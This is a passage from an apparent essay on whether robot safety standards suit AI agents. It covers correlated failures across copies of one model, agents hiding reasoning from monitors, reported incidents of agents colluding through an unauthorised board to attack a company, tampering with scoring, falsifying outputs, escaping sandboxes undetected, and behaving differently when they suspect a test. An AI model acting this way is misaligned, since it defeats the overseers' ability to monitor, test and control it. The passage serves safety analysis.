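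Agents are also becoming harder to monitor. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring easy are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of their measurements, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can't detect what the agent works out without writing it down.

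### Copies that fail together

Machine designers already worry about a single cause making several protections fail at once. This is the normal situation with AI agents, because thousands of them may run on copies of one model and share its blind spots.

If an agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a second agent checks its work and independently misses one mistake in 20, one payment in 20,000 goes out wrong. But if the checker is a copy of the first agent, it may misread the same invoices in the same way. If it therefore misses 80% of the mistakes, one payment in 1,250 goes out wrong, which is only slightly safer than using one agent.

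Shared mistakes also change when harm occurs. If 1,000 companies use such agents and each has a serious failure once in 1,000 days on average, independent failures will affect about one company a day. If all the agents fail on the same day, for example because the tax office has redesigned a form, the average is the same, but there are no failures for almost three years and then 1,000 companies need help at once. Insurers and banks can cope much more easily with failures that are spread out.

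Agents can also act together, unlike scanners and brakes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that over seven days in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised message board. More than 50 had posted on it within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

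The separate sandboxes were meant to work like separate robot cells, keeping one machine's problem from spreading to another. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. A risk assessment of one agent in its own sandbox would probably have missed this.

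This is one incident, and the investigation covered almost nothing outside those seven days. It also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal model that Greenblatt calls highly persistent, which may not be typical of the agents companies can buy. But the incident shows that nobody can simply assume that isolated agents fail independently.

A company could use models from different developers, just as a robot designer pairs a laser scanner with an ultrasonic sensor. This should help with ordinary mistakes such as misread invoices, but it may help less with agents that exceed their limits. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation and found similar problems in models from other providers, though Mythos 5 had them to an unusual degree. The Decoder reports that METR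 has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

Copies do have one advantage, because a developer who corrects a mistake in the model can give every copy the correction. The same is true of robots that share software.

### An agent that works against its limits

Robot standards deal mainly with parts that fail and people who misuse the machine in foreseeable ways, such as a worker propping open the gate in the fence around a robot arm. The arm itself does not try to open the gate.

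Deliberate attacks were a late addition to these rules. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots adds cybersecurity requirements, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Both deal with attackers from outside, and neither seems to cover a robot whose own planner searches for a way around the speed limiter.

The reliability of a safeguard means something different when a system searches for gaps. Suppose a barrier blocks all but one of 10,000 possible actions. An agent that acts without regard to the barrier will rarely find the gap. An agent that tries a different action every second will find it in less than three hours. The barrier is equally good in both cases, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour doesn't describe the difference.

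Some of OpenAI's agents worked against their own oversight. Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with the automatic scoring of their tasks and with records of their actions. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified outputs that investigators saw were easy to notice, and the investigators found no case of an agent successfully altering the original transcripts. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. They most often joined the attack to find out how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

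This makes the incident less sinister, but it is still nearly as dangerous, because a safeguard has to withstand an agent that treats it as an obstacle to finishing a task, whether or not the agent means to harm people.

Newer models seem less inclined to do this. In November 2026, Anthropic tested how often its models would use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the results:

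| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The twelvefold drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is a big improvement and shows that developers can reduce this behaviour, which is a reason not to treat the fifth premise as hopeless. But if a company's agents came across 1,000 such gaps a month and behaved as in the test, they would still use about 31 of them.

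AISI's test of the same model looks less reassuring because it measured ability instead of inclination. AISI asked a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, without its safeguards, to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

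Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox without being asked, but it is better than earlier models at leaving undetected when asked to. Training a robot arm to move more gently would not also make it better at getting over a safety fence.

A safeguard can still be put where the agent can't reach it, for example on the bank's own computers. Robot designers do the same with a separate limiter, and that approach is right for agents too. But the company then has to show that the agent can't reach the safeguard, and the usual tests with worn parts and clumsy users won't show that. It needs people who try as hard as they can to get past the safeguard, as computer security testers do. It also needs to notice when they or an agent succeed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not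 kept up with what AI can do.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

An AI model can detect a test, and may behave differently during it, without anyone having intended this. A forklift's brake works the same way whether a worker or a dummy is in front of it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but people had programmed the cars to do so.

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, though it was not necessarily sure and did not necessarily behave differently as a result. A stricter measure from Anthropic counts cases where a model's awareness of being tested appears to shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the result for Mythos 5.2 as 43% of test transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post's main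 criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

In the worst case, most of the test evidence would be worthless. Suppose a model goes through 3,000 test runs without a dangerous action. By the rule of three, its failure rate should be below one in 1,000. But suppose it also suspects a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 120 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they show only that its failure rate in those situations should be below one in 40.

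The effect can also go the other way. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so it might not have behaved better if it had believed they were real. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

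An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test poses a separate danger. A company's real database can look much like a practice database, so an agent that is careless with practice databases may delete the real one.

Developers can make tests more realistic and keep watching their agents in use. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says one limit of its assessment is that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes. Pogorelec adds that stated suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

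The problem is much smaller for tests of the safeguard. The bank won't let the payment agent overdraw its small account, whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested. Evidence that a limit holds therefore carries over from robots to AI agents better than evidence that the system behaves well.

### Harm other than injury

Even if all six premises held, the robot standards would measure the wrong harm for most agents, because they count injuries and agents mostly cause other kinds of loss. An agent can send money to a criminal, accept a contract on bad terms, publish a patient's records or delete a company's only copy of its accounts.

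A company can write its own definitions of severity, as in the example of the three agents, but it can't use the knowledge behind the original ones. ISO can set limits on force and pressure for each part of the body because people's bodies are fairly similar, whereas their finances vary much more. Mistakenly paying out €5,000 may be a slight loss for a large company and a serious one for a family with €6,000 in savings.

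Financial harm can also be too small to notice in any one case. If an agent overcharges a million customers by €2 each, the method would give each loss the lowest severity because it is slight and reversible, even though the customers lose €2 million in total.

Exposure also means something different for AI agents. A robot can hit only people within its reach, but an agent that publishes patient records can harm people in other countries who have never heard of it. They cannot avoid the harm by moving away, and it may continue for years as other people copy the records.

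Some agents can injure people, so the difference is one of proportion. An agent might give medical advice or control laboratory equipment, and AISI lists critical national infrastructure among the settings where agents may work. The standards' definition of harm fits these agents well. For other agents, someone has to decide how serious a harm such as leaked records is compared with a physical injury, which robot engineers have never had to do.

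### Slow standards that cost money

Robot standards also change more slowly than AI models. ISO began revising its standard for personal care robots in 2021 and still hasn't published the new edition. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about four months after AISI's incident with Mythos 5. A committee that had started writing limits for Mythos 5 would have done little more than agree on definitions by the time Mythos 5.2 came out.

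Robot safety standards change slowly for good reasons. Standards bodies from many countries have to agree on the text, and manufacturers who redesign a product to meet a standard want that standard to last. ISO can also publish a less formal document in the meantime, as it did in 2016 for people and robots sharing a space. Some content stays useful for years, such as the advice to change the machine before adding guards and warnings, which dates from 2010 or earlier and still holds. But anything that depends on what current AI models can do, such as how often they get out of a sandbox, would be out of date by the time it was published.

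The price of the standards is a smaller obstacle, but it matters more for agents than for robots. Applying the standard for personal care robots also requires others that it refers to, and five standards at its price would cost about 1,000 Swiss francs. That is trivial for a company that builds robots, but a student can build an agent in a weekend for much less. The price also keeps customers, journalists and employees from checking what a manufacturer had to do. Singapore and the United States publish their guidance on agents for free, so a developer choosing between that guidance and the robot standards will probably read the guidance first.
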